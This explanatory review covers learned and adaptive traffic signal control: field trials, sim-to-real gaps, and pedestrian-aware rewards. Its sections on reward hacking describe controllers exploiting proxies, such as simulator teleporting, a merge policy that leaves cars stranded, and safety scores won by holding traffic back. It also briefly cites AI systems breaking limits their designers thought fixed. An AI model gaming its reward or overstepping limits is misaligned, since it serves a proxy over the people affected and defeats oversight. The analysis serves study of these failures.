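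Alternating the weeks was a good choice because a steady rise or fall in traffic would affect both methods about equally. But each method ran for at most 15 evenings, the developers did the measuring, and the paper doesn't report how much queues varied from one evening to the next. It also has no comparison with an adaptive system such as SCATS. The street test provides little evidence of how well the model picks phases, because the model mainly turned a forecast into a plan there, and part of any gain may come from the forecast.

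### Automatic plans in Beijing

In Chaoyang, a district of Beijing, 62 junctions have come under a new control system since June 2026. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five software agents from the contractor, Qianfang Technology, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. They use data from navigation apps and roadside video. The diagnosis agent looks for congestion and blocked junctions, the optimisation agent generates a new timing plan, and the control agent sends it to the signals. Police officers used to do this work junction by junction, whereas a full round of checks now takes 15 to 20 minutes.

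A return trip on Chaoyang Road passes 58 signals. Outside peak hours, drivers used to stop 18 or 19 times and now stop seven or eight times, about 60 percent less often. The same article reports that stops on main roads fell by 25.2 percent after the green lights were coordinated, and that average delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15 percent. It attributes these smaller figures to "monitoring" but doesn't say who did it, over what period or against what baseline. The Chaoyang Road figure covers only off-peak driving, when coordination is easiest, so it doesn't show how well the whole system performs.

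Haidian district has a separate system at 19 junctions, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Cameras follow each vehicle's path, and a large AI model analyses traffic volumes, queues and congestion. The software can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. At 13 of the junctions, average speed rose by about 21 percent and a congestion index fell by about 19 percent. The article contrasts the system with signals whose timing stays the same all day, which is an easy baseline to beat, and again doesn't say who measured the change. In October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明（唠"科"）* (2026) still described Beijing's AI signal control as a pilot.

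### Eight hours in Chattanooga

A field test in Chattanooga, Tennessee, was far smaller but is much better documented. A team led by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) controlled four junctions on Shallowford Road from 11:30 am to 1:30 pm on four days in June 2021, or eight hours in total. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes each step.

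The software used model predictive control, which involves no learning. It estimated the number of vehicles on each approach from the last five minutes of data, used a traffic model to calculate the best splits and sent them to the signals. Four minutes later it repeated the calculation with new measurements. It did not change the cycle length or offsets.

The team compared delay and energy use on those four days with the weeks before and after, when the city's own midday plan was running. They used only those weeks because demand patterns were still changing. NREL's *Digital Twin Project Green Lights Traffic Congestion Improvements* reports a reduction in delay of up to 32 percent. That figure is a maximum, and with only four days of data, one unusually quiet lunch hour could shift the result considerably.

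### Scheduling greens in Pittsburgh and Richardson

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Surtrac, which began controlling nine signals in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district in June 2012. It treats a junction as a machine in a workshop and each group of approaching vehicles as a job the machine must finish without a break (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020, *Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing*). Cameras detect the vehicles, and each signal sends its neighbours data on the traffic heading towards them. The software then searches for an order of jobs that keeps waiting times low.

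Suppose a side street has green with three cars queueing, and ten cars are 12 seconds away on the main street. The three cars need about six seconds to leave and the phase change takes about five, so the signal can clear the side street and still give the ten cars a green when they arrive. Surtrac repeats this kind of calculation continually with fresh data. Its developers reported that travel times fell by more than 25 percent on average and waiting times by 40 percent compared with the signals' earlier timing. Press coverage often calls Surtrac AI, but it does not use learning, so its results are not evidence for reinforcement learning.

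DALI, built by Torabi and colleagues, controlled three junctions on Waterview Parkway in Richardson, Texas. Each junction has a software agent that draws up several possible timings, estimates the total delay under each and picks the one with the least delay. In the paper's example, three cars will reach the junction on the main road after 2, 3 and 9 seconds, and two cars will arrive on the side road after 6 seconds. If the main road keeps its green for 9 seconds and yellow takes 1 second, the two side-road cars wait 4 seconds each, for a total of 8. If the main road's green ends after 3 seconds, the side road can have green from second 4 to second 8 and the main road gets it back at second 9, so no car has to wait.

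When a phase becomes congested, its agent proposes a longer green and queries neighbouring agents about how the extra traffic would affect them. They may query their own neighbours before replying. Reinforcement learning sets only three thresholds, which determine how heavy the traffic must be to count as congestion, how long it must last, and how far the queries spread.

Torabi and colleagues compared DALI with the city's existing system, which works much like SCATS, for about 260 hours each. Average delay per vehicle at each junction was 27.94 seconds under the city's system and 16.73 under DALI, a reduction of 40 percent. Weekends made up 45 percent of DALI's hours but only 27 percent of the other system's, which favours DALI if weekend traffic is lighter. The reduction was just as large in the fairer comparison of weekday peaks alone, from 43.2 to 24.4 seconds. This is a strong result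 against an adaptive baseline, but it comes from one short street, the two systems ran one after the other, and two of the paper's four authors worked for the city. The delay figures must also rely on estimates, because the junctions have only wire loops.

### VivaCity's learned policy

The clearest case of reinforcement learning directly controlling public signals comes from VivaCity, a British company that makes camera-based traffic sensors. It worked with Transport for Greater Manchester, the region's transport authority, which already had more than 750 junctions on SCOOT and over 250 on MOVA, a British adaptive system for individual junctions. David Watts, an engineer at the authority, told Searles that running the new system in one of the larger SCOOT regions would allow a direct comparison.

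VivaCity's sensors distinguish nine types of road user, and the company used their data to calibrate a detailed simulation of the streets. It trained the policy in that simulation before connecting it to live sensor data. In 2020, learned policies controlled three neighbouring junctions separately. By September 2021, a single policy had controlled five junctions together on the border between Manchester and Salford, according to Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, which prints an extract from the company's own paper. By then, the policy was also controlling one junction from 7 am to 7 pm without constant human monitoring, in a test that compared it with the existing control.

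The company reported early results in which journeys on key routes were 30 percent shorter while the policy was in control. It had also found 45 percent less waiting than under actuated control, but only in simulation. The extract doesn't include the number of days or vehicles behind the 30 percent figure. According to the same extract, SCOOT's performance often falls by up to 30 percent as its settings go out of date. If the existing control in Manchester had deteriorated that much, recalibrating it might have produced much of the same gain without any learning.

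A later trial in Cambridge compared the learned policy with a stronger baseline, a recently recalibrated version of MOVA. Journey times for motor traffic were similar, according to a statement by VivaCity's chief executive that Connecting Cambridgeshire published. According to the same page, the gain at one Salford junction in 2021 was 23 percent. This contrast is what one would expect if poor calibration explained the Manchester results, but it doesn't prove that, because the streets and the existing systems also differed between the two places.

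An outside evaluator assessed the Cambridgeshire trial. VivaCity's summary of the evaluation lists findings only about the sensors, which it says were as accurate as loops by day and night, captured the same variation in traffic and gave richer data on how road users behave. The summary gives no journey times, so the claim that the policy matched MOVA rests on the company and its public partner, although a company has little reason to understate its own results. Connecting Cambridgeshire also reports significant benefits for walking and cycling, but gives no figures.

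In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a real junction in Lemgo, Germany, using a simulation of the junction with its real phases. On the street, the policy would choose the next phase, and a separate logic unit in the roadside controller would carry out the change safely. The paper describes a plan for deployment rather than a field trial, and the junction still needed extra cameras or radar to collect the data the policy required.

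### Why learned control is still rare

Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in *The Real Deal* (2022) that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed a signal controller based on reinforcement learning. VivaCity had done so two years earlier, but it presented its work at a trade symposium, and their review relied on Google Scholar searches. Such deployments are still rare, with the known cases covering a few dozen junctions at most. Even adaptive control without learning is uncommon in the United States, where it covers about 4 percent of more than 300,000 signals, according to figures that Torabi and colleagues cited in 2020. They attributed this to the cost of detectors, a shortage of skilled staff and doubts about the benefits, and all three also apply to learned control.

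Sensors are the first practical obstacle, because street detectors miss some vehicles and sometimes fail, whereas a simulator can report every vehicle exactly. In Chattanooga, the fish-eye cameras above each junction captured little of the traffic further back. Wang and colleagues therefore marked out virtual detectors in the view from the next junction upstream, tried several in each lane and kept those with the most plausible readings. For some approaches they had no good data, so they entered constant values based on past traffic. In Richardson, failed detectors either stuck in one state or switched on and off at random, so Torabi and colleagues had to add software that replaced the faulty readings with estimates.

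Communications caused trouble too. The clocks in Richardson's controllers disagreed, so one agent's message about a passing car gave its neighbour the wrong arrival time. To request a green, DALI's agents switched on a virtual detector, and the controller responded as if a car were waiting. When the connection dropped, the detector stayed on, which gave one phase its maximum green in every cycle and the others their minimum. The team then set the controller to take back control of the junction after two minutes without contact. Before the Chattanooga test, the city had to upgrade its controllers' software, and Siemens, which made the controllers, supplied a server to pass commands to them.

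A policy can also perform worse when real conditions differ from those in its training simulator, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. Performance can drop even when a policy moves from one simulated network to another. Zou and colleagues tested MPLight, the pressure-based controller from the Manhattan simulations, on simulated streets in the Chinese city of Jinan. The average travel time was 311 seconds when MPLight had trained on those streets and 455 seconds when it had trained on a different grid, about the same as the 453 seconds under fixed-time control. Max pressure, a simple rule, averaged 274 seconds. Traffic-R1 averaged 270 seconds without training on those streets, so it transferred well but beat max pressure by only 1.5 percent.

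Researchers can narrow the gap between simulation and real streets by varying the simulated traffic and adding random sensor errors during training, so that the policy doesn't depend on perfect data. But Chen and colleagues note in their review that most simulations still give every car the same size and free-flowing speed. Real streets also have buses, bicycles and pedestrians.

Cities also want assurance before they hand a junction to a learned controller. Chen and colleagues argue that authorities need to know the controller will follow rules such as minimum greens, and that engineers must be able to understand and adjust what it does. An engineer can read a fixed-time plan line by line but can't do the same with a neural network's weights. Traffic-R1 writes out reasons for its choices, but its developers say they could not study the kinds of errors language models make in large-scale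 traffic, partly because of restrictions by the traffic authorities.

In Richardson, approval for three junctions took two years, even though reinforcement learning only tuned thresholds there. Traffic engineers checked the algorithms, and the researchers built a simulation of the city's whole road network for the transport director to review. They showed the city manager tests on past traffic, connected real controllers to the simulation, and finally showed the city council results based on live data.

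How much a city gains from a learned controller depends on the condition of its existing signals. Where the plans are old, a conventional retiming may achieve much of the same improvement and cost less. Where engineers have just recalibrated an adaptive system, the Cambridge trial suggests that journey times may not improve. A learned controller could still pay for itself by needing less upkeep. Watts hoped that Manchester's system would adapt to changes in traffic without the periodic recalibration that SCOOT and MOVA often need. Testing this would require running both kinds of system without adjustment for several years, longer than any of these trials ran a single policy.

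## How a reward can differ from what a city wants

A controller can receive a higher reward while its junction gets worse for the people who use it. Training is a form of proxy optimisation because it searches for policies that increase the reward, which is a proxy for the city's aims. Reward hacking happens when training produces a policy that increases the reward but serves those aims less well. This requires no trickery, since the policy only has to do what training rewarded.

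Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it but lowers the true objective. Suppose drivers lose 30 seconds on average under one policy and pedestrians wait 25 seconds. Under another, drivers lose 28 seconds and pedestrians wait 50. A reward based on vehicle delay ranks the second policy higher. A city that cares equally about both groups would choose the first, so the reward is hackable in this case.

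Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. If it covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the second result. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything left out matters less, taken together, than any single thing left in, which is clearly not the case when a reward leaves out pedestrians at a busy crossing.

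The robot has only eight possible policies. If a controller can follow any policy, including randomised ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two gives every policy the same score. This happens because J is a weighted sum, in which each situation's reward is multiplied by how often the policy reaches that situation. When those frequencies can shift in any direction, some small shift raises the proxy's sum and lowers the true objective's. With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists if the list meets a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem, but vehicle delay may not be such a proxy.

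The definition is very strict because it treats a loss of one second the same as gridlock. Skalse and colleagues accept that this weakens their practical conclusion. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use a looser definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2025. For reward hacking to occur under this definition, the optimised policy must do worse on the true objective than some reference policy. This is the more practical test for a city, because the obvious reference is whatever the signal already runs.

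### Five faults in a reward

| Fault | Example at a signal |
|---|---|
| Something is omitted | The reward adds up vehicle delay, so a pedestrian's wait costs nothing |
| The weights are wrong | A stop counts the same as one second of delay, though the city is mainly worried about exhaust from cars pulling away |
| The sensors miss part of it | A camera covers the last 50 metres of a queue, and the cars behind that cost nothing |
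| The measured area or period is too small | Long reds at the edge of the network shorten the queues inside it and lengthen those outside |
| The simulator can be exploited | The simulator removes cars that have been stuck for too long, so the queue gets shorter |

A junction can have several of these faults at once, but they need different remedies. Better cameras won't correct a badly chosen weight, which is for the city to decide. Pedestrians, buses, fairness and traffic that moves to other streets all raise problems of omission or measurement that need a longer explanation. The simulator fault is more technical and depends on details that published results rarely mention.

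### Cars that the simulator loses

When the first car in a queue has stood still for 300 seconds, SUMO treats it as gridlocked, removes it from the road and places it on the next free stretch of its route. If there is no room, the car travels on invisibly at the average speed of the roads it would have used, until a gap opens or its route ends. SUMO's manual calls this teleporting. The rule as documented depends on how long the car has stood, so it would also apply to a car held at a red light for more than 300 seconds. The next car then starts its own 300-second wait, so a lane that never gets a green light still loses up to 12 cars an hour.

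*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) warns that teleporting clears congestion the controller itself has caused, so comparisons tend to favour the controllers with the most teleports. This biases testing, but it doesn't show that training steers a policy towards gridlock. A reward based on queue length would, however, give some credit for each car that teleporting removes.

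Measurements can also miss cars that are waiting to enter the simulated network. If the road where a car should start is full, SUMO keeps the car in a queue outside the network, and an optional setting discards cars that wait there too long. According to SUMO's *TripInfo* page, the simulator's record of each trip lists this wait separately from the trip's duration. A car that waits four minutes to enter and then drives for two has a recorded duration of two minutes. By default, SUMO writes the record only when a car arrives, so cars still stuck when the simulation ends have no record.

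*Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) and *Topology-Assisted Spatio-Temporal Pattern Disentangling for Scalable MARL in Large-scale Autonomous Traffic Control* (2025) both average travel time over completed trips only. A controller that lets half the cars through quickly and leaves the rest stuck can score well on that measure.

Leaving out cars that are waiting to enter a full lane can also affect training. A lane 150 metres long holds about 20 cars. If the reward falls by one point for each queued car, that lane can lower it by at most about 20 points at each step, even if 60 more cars are waiting to enter. Once the lane is full, keeping it on red doesn't increase the penalty per step. A street camera with a short view limits the penalty in the same way.

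Researchers can easily turn off teleporting for gridlock, or at least report how often it happened. A reply on SUMO's mailing list, *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues*, recommends adding the time vehicles spend waiting to enter the network to the time they lose on the road, and recording the vehicles that never entered.

### Telling a bad reward from ordinary failure

A learned controller can also do badly for reasons unrelated to its reward. Checking its score on that reward helps identify the cause. If the street is worse off despite a high score, the reward is at fault, whereas a low score means that training failed or conditions changed. The Manchester controllers trained to reduce waiting time did poorly even on waiting time in heavy traffic, so they had failed to learn what the reward was meant to teach.

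Many papers don't report enough for readers to make this check. In *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), signals trained on pressure produced 451,718 seconds of total travel time in heavy simulated traffic. A fixed signal plan produced 355,699, and signals trained on average speed produced 208,443. Pressure was evidently a poor choice of reward there, but we can't tell from travel times alone whether the controllers achieved low pressure but trips were still long, or whether they never learned to reduce pressure.

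Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, separate the causes by introducing them one at a time. They train controllers in CityFlow and then run them in SUMO, which stands in for the real street. The two simulators agree closely until the team introduces one of four gaps:

- In the observation gap, readings are noisy, detectors fail or their range is short.
- In the action gap, the signal carries out a request late, or refuses it because its phases have to follow a set order.
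- In the transition gap, drivers behave differently from those in training, for example because of snow.
- In the reward gap, the team scores the controller on an objective that it was not trained on.

The benchmark has 33 such settings, 18 remedies and 10 road networks. The networks have 1 to 16 signals and are based on places in the United States, Germany and China. The team applied each remedy to a deep Q-network and to PressLight, the pressure-based controller. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The simulations include only vehicles, so they can't show effects on pedestrians.

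Delayed actions lengthened travel time most. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, but each decision took effect 20 to 60 seconds later, as might happen at a signal that shows drivers a countdown, so two to six decisions were pending at any moment. Remedies that predicted the traffic at the time a decision would take effect recovered most of the loss, far more than training with the delay but without prediction.

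Short-range detectors could be just as damaging at a particular junction. At one in Bullhead City, Arizona, the learned controller's average travel time was 118 seconds in the training simulator, but rose to 2,333 seconds when the detectors covered only the last 100 metres of each approach. Max pressure averaged 123 seconds with the same detectors. Adding a network that estimated the true readings brought the learned controller back to about 127 seconds. The reward was the same throughout, so changing it would not have addressed the cause.

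### Objectives hidden from the controller

To study the reward gap, Al Rafi and colleagues wrote four objectives that they did not use to train the controllers. Each objective is the negative of a weighted sum of costs. The emissions cost is SUMO's estimate of the carbon dioxide produced. The fairness cost is the largest difference in vehicles served between any two approaches that have traffic waiting. The safety cost is the number of vehicles that come within 1.5 seconds of hitting the one in front. For example, a car 10 metres behind another and closing at 8 metres per second would hit it in 1.25 seconds, so it counts.

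The team measured each controller's regret, which is how far its score fell short of the score of an "oracle", a policy trained in SUMO on the hidden objective. The table gives the weights, and the deep Q-network's regret at the single junction in Bullhead City. The objectives have different scales, so regret is comparable only within a row.

| Objective | Weights | Regret with no remedy | Regret after inferring the weights |
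|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Queue 1, delay 1, waiting 0.5 | 0.373 | 0.089 |
| Emissions | Carbon dioxide 2, queue 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| Fairness | Fairness 2, waiting 1, queue 0.5 | 8.424 | 1.587 |
| Safety | Near-collisions 2, queue 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

Some of this regret has a source other than the choice of objective. There is regret even on the efficiency objective, which the team included as a check because it uses the same kinds of cost as the training reward. All four oracles also had shorter travel times than the original controller, at 122 to 123 seconds against 127, even though the fairness oracle cut the gap in vehicles served from 682 to zero. At this junction, then, the original controller was just not very good, rather than sacrificing fairness for speed, and the oracles had the advantage of training in the simulator used for the test.

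Only one of the three remedies for the reward gap typically did better than no remedy. It trains several short trial policies, each on a single cost, runs them in SUMO and records each run's overall score. A regression estimates the hidden weights from those scores, and the controller is then retrained with the estimated weights. The other two remedies tested many sets of weights and kept the best resulting policy, but they typically did worse than no remedy.

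Part of that advantage is built in, because the inference method keeps the original policy as one of its candidates and so can never do worse. In 38 of 80 cases it changed nothing. The method also requires someone to score each trial run on everything the city cares about. SUMO can do that instantly, but a city would have to measure emissions and near-collisions on the street.

The hidden objectives were hackable too. The team's first fairness objective counted only queues and the difference in vehicles served between approaches. In gridlock no approach gets served, so that difference is close to zero, and a policy that left traffic gridlocked scored better than one that shared the green fairly. The team then added waiting time to the objective. The safety objective has a similar flaw, which remains in the benchmark. At a junction in Cologne, the policy trained on it improved its safety score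 from 0.780 to 0.362, where lower is better. But it let through only about 1,000 vehicles in an hour, down from nearly 2,000, and average travel time rose from 55 to 371 seconds. Cars standing in a queue rarely collide, so holding traffic back can improve the score. A city that added a safety term to its reward without enough weight on movement could get the same result.

### A merge onto a highway

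The best-known traffic example of reward hacking involves automated cars rather than traffic signals. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulated a slip road joining a highway. A learned policy controlled the acceleration of some of the cars, and the rest followed a model of human driving. The true aim was to reduce average journey time while limiting hard acceleration. In one version, the reward used the average speed of all the cars instead of journey time.

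Small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all ten slow to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays put and the other nine continue at 30, the average across all ten is 27. The speed reward is therefore higher when the tenth car never finishes its journey.

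Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. With five of the nine, more capable policies did worse on the true aim. In four of those five, the change came suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so it was hard to predict from smaller networks. Three of the five were in the traffic setting. One of the traffic rewards measured speed only near the merge, an example of measuring too small an area.

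Average speed was also the best reward in the Manchester comparison, so a proxy that works at one junction can fail on a different road. Whether a proxy can be hacked depends on the environment and the available policies, as well as on the proxy and the true reward.

Later researchers have used the merge to test remedies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from the faulty reward and correct it. They pair runs of the trained policy with runs of a safe reference policy and collect judgements of which run in each pair is better. They use these judgements to learn a correction, which mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that scored too well, and then retrain the policy. This took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The judgements were calculated from the true objective, so the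 experiments don't show how well the method would work with real people who disagree about a junction.

Liu and colleagues train a policy without asking anyone about the true objective. They assume that this objective correlates with the proxy to some known degree in the situations a reference policy encounters, and train for the worst objective that fits this assumption. The resulting policy still optimises the proxy but is penalised for straying from the reference policy. Across five environments, its worst-case results were better than those of an earlier method that also penalises straying. For a traffic signal, the same approach would mean staying fairly close to the city's existing timing. That is probably sensible, but it limits how much a learned controller can improve on the old plan. Neither paper tested its method on traffic signals.

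### Crude targets and stronger search

An engineer could fairly object that every target is a proxy. SCOOT has optimised little more than the sum of its estimated queues since the 1970s, and cities have kept using it. Shorter queues benefit most people at a junction, including bus passengers and anyone breathing the exhaust.

Sim2Signal gives this objection some support. Even with no remedy, learned controllers whose reward ignored emissions, fairness and near-collisions scored better than a fixed plan on these hidden objectives in 79 of 80 cases, at least when the objectives were combined with queues. But the fixed plan, which gave every phase 30 seconds, was a very weak baseline. In the same tables, max pressure beat the learned controllers without a remedy in 15 of the 80 cases, mostly on safety or fairness.

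The objection is less convincing when a learner can effectively search a wider range of policies. Pan and colleagues call this range optimisation power, and it depends on the size of the learner's network, the length of training, the detail of its inputs and the precision of its actions. The classic SCOOT has little of it, because it makes small changes and keeps every phase in the cycle. A quiet side street therefore gets a green each cycle, however little it adds to the total. Engineers may never have needed to include that street in the target, because the structure of the plan protected it. A policy that can choose any phase at each decision doesn't provide this protection unless somebody limits how long a movement can stay red.

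Queues and delay have a long record of success as measures of signal performance, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they make good rewards. The record comes from the traffic situations that older controllers produce, and a learned policy can create different ones. In most of the tests by Pan and colleagues, the faulty reward correlated strongly with the true one, yet reward hacking still occurred.

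How likely this is at a real signal is uncertain. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Some systems gamed the training reward, while others broke limits that their designers had thought were fixed. The researchers argue that more capable models can make both problems worse, but they chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. The signal studies described so far don't settle the question either, because none trained progressively larger policies on the same reward and measured the effects on the city's other aims.

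## Pedestrians, and counting people instead of vehicles

Most researchers train signal controllers without any penalty for the time people spend waiting to cross. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 studies of learned control at groups of junctions and found only two that included pedestrians in the reward. Adding a pedestrian term doesn't always help. In one simulation the reward gave pedestrians and vehicles equal weight, yet the walk signal almost never appeared.

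### Three ways to add up delay

Vehicle delay is the sum of the delays to all vehicles, so a full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver. Pedestrian delay is the time people on foot spend waiting for a walk signal. Person delay combines the two and counts everyone once:

person delay = Σ o(i) · d(i) + Σ w(j)

where d(i) is the delay to vehicle i, o(i) is the number of people in it, and w(j) is the wait of pedestrian j. Researchers often report averages per vehicle and per pedestrian instead. Those are useful, but they don't show which group lost more time in total unless we also know how many people were in each.

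Suppose 12 cars carrying 18 people are waiting on a main street. A bus carrying 30 people is waiting on the side street, and beside it 20 pedestrians are waiting to cross the main street. The people on whichever street goes second wait another 30 seconds.

| | Side street waits | Main street waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay | 1 × 30 = 30 | 12 × 30 = 360 |
| Person delay | (30 + 20) × 30 = 1,500 | 18 × 30 = 540 |

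Counting people instead of vehicles changes which street the signal should serve first, from the main street to the side street, and by a wide margin. Either the bus passengers, at 900 person-seconds, or the pedestrians, at 600, would be enough on their own to reverse the choice. Ordinary sensors would not measure this difference, because the loops would register only thirteen vehicles and the push button only one press.

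Minimising person delay doesn't always favour pedestrians. With no bus and only five pedestrians, making the side street wait adds 150 person-seconds of delay, while making the cars wait adds 540, so the cars go first whether the controller minimises person delay or vehicle delay.

### Thirty rewards at a junction with crossings

*Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) added pedestrians to the Manchester comparison of rewards described earlier. The simulation, again calibrated with three and a half months of camera data, modelled a real junction in Greater Manchester with six incoming lanes and four crossings. Some of the controllers later ran the real junction. Each controller could choose green for north–south traffic, green for east–west traffic, or a phase that stopped all vehicles and let people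 cross on every side. It could extend any phase in steps of 0.6 seconds, with no maximum.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton tested 30 versions of a reward of the form aR_v + bR_p, where R_v scores the outcome for vehicles, R_p scores it for pedestrians, and the weights a and b add up to 1. For rewards that were sensitive to the weights, they tried giving pedestrians 50, 80 and 95 percent of the weight. As before, they kept the best of ten controllers for each reward and ran it 100 times at each of three levels of demand. The table gives average waits in seconds for some of these controllers at 1,714 vehicles an hour (normal) and 2,117 (peak).

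| Reward or rule | Vehicles, normal | Pedestrians, normal | Vehicles, peak | Pedestrians, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.39 | 849.52 | 8.59 | 849.52 |
| Delay, 80% on pedestrians | 8.39 | 46.78 | 11.52 | 78.91 |
| Delay, 95% on pedestrians | 7.92 | 26.21 | 11.38 | 30.30 |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 7.80 | 41.05 | 14.65 | 110.34 |
| Waiting time, 95% on pedestrians | 8.26 | 19.00 | 16.51 | 19.24 |
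| Queue length | 7.87 | 16.47 | 10.68 | 17.73 |
| Average speed, with number of people waiting | 7.86 | 14.79 | 12.34 | 15.43 |
| Throughput, equal weights | 18.71 | 23.60 | 35.28 | 26.26 |
| Throughput, 95% on pedestrians | 26.28 | 101.07 | 56.39 | 130.98 |
| Actuated control | 10.62 | 38.36 | 18.73 | 51.62 |
| Longest queue first | 6.92 | 196.09 | 10.02 | 397.20 |

The delay reward with equal weights produced the shortest vehicle waits of all 30 at normal demand, so a study that measured only vehicles would have ranked it first. But pedestrians waited over 14 minutes on average, and the average would have been longer if the runs had lasted more than 30 minutes. If people arrived at a steady rate and nobody ever crossed, the average wait by the end of a 30-minute run would be about 15 minutes. The pedestrian average was also identical at all three levels of demand, which makes sense if the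 walk phase almost never ran.

The two conventional rules weren't good for pedestrians either. Actuated control extended the green by 1.5 seconds whenever it detected a vehicle, so it was slow to reach the walk phase. The longest-queue rule served pedestrians only when those waiting outnumbered the vehicles at each sensor.

### Why the walk signal disappeared

The equal weights can't fully explain the long pedestrian waits. At normal demand, about 857 vehicles arrive in half an hour, and each waits 1.5 seconds less under the delay controller with equal weights than under the one with 95 percent of the weight on pedestrians. That saves some 1,300 seconds in total, but each pedestrian waits 823 seconds more. If even two people want to cross in that half-hour, the equal-weight controller does worse overall, even when a second of anyone's time counts the same. It therefore did badly on something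 close to its own objective, so part of the problem is how it learned.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton give much the same explanation as the vehicle-only study, which is that delay, waiting time and throughput accumulate between actions, while queue length and average speed do not. A walk phase also lasts many times longer than a 0.6-second extension.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose six people are waiting to cross, and a walk phase would hold ten vehicles for 12 seconds. Assume that each penalty covers only the time since the last decision. Extending the current green by 0.6 seconds then costs 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 for the people waiting. With the study's discount factor of 0.8, repeating that choice forever costs

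3.6 + 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.8² × 3.6 + … = 3.6 / (1 − 0.8) = 18

Starting the walk phase adds an immediate penalty of 10 × 12 = 120, while postponing it adds 18. At equal weights, the controller gets a lower penalty by postponing the walk phase indefinitely. With 95 percent of the weight on pedestrians, the penalty is 0.95 × 18 = 17.1 for postponing and 0.05 × 120 = 6 for starting the walk phase, so people get to cross.

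A queue reward counts who is waiting at each decision, regardless of how long the phase lasted. Postponing the walk phase adds a penalty of 6 each time, or 30 in total. Running it adds a penalty of 10 when it ends, then smaller penalties as the ten vehicles clear. The walk phase has the lower total penalty, even without any special weighting. This sketch leaves out the rest of the traffic, but it fits the pattern in the table fairly well.

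The controller's input showed whether any pedestrian had pressed the button during the last 12 seconds of readings, but not how many people were waiting or when they had arrived. The controller therefore could not distinguish someone who had waited 13 seconds from someone who had waited five minutes.

Under the throughput reward, giving pedestrians more weight made them wait longer. Their average wait at normal demand rose from 23.6 seconds with equal weights to 52.0 seconds with 80 percent of the weight on pedestrians and 101.1 seconds with 95 percent. A throughput reward gives the same credit for a pedestrian who crosses after ten seconds as for one who crosses after a hundred, so a larger weight still doesn't penalise waiting. That could explain why the extra weight didn't help, but it is less clear why it made waits longer. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton say only that the best weights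 depend on the form of the reward.

The queue and speed rewards are practical for cities because they needed no such tuning. A weight that works at one junction may fail at the next, and finding it takes engineering time that learning was supposed to save. The result applies to deep Q-networks, and other learning methods may respond differently to the same rewards.

### Training on vehicles and pedestrians together

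Zhang and colleagues trained a controller directly on person delay. They simulated three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, with cars, buses and pedestrians. Each second, their software counts everyone waiting to cross and everyone in a vehicle moving at less than 5 km/h, so people in a car moving at 6 km/h are not counted. The reward is minus the total. Holding fifty people for 30 seconds therefore lowers the summed reward by 1,500, as in the bus example.

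In the off-peak test, the controller averaged 98 seconds of delay per vehicle and 77 seconds of waiting per pedestrian. Another learned controller cut the pedestrian wait to 46 seconds but raised vehicle delay to 156. The first had the lower average across all travellers, 87 seconds per person against 126, because far more people were in vehicles than on foot. Counting everyone equally can leave pedestrians waiting longer than they need to, at least on a street where they are a minority, and a lower average does not show that this is fair.

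Pedestrians waited far longer, 316 seconds, under a coordinated fixed-time plan, but that plan averaged 111 seconds of delay per person across all travellers, less than the second learned controller's 126. Its pedestrian figure is a weak baseline because a wait of over five minutes is several times a normal signal cycle, and the team calculated the plan from vehicle volumes alone. The simulation also supplied the exact number of people in each vehicle, which a city would have to estimate from cameras and bus passenger counts.

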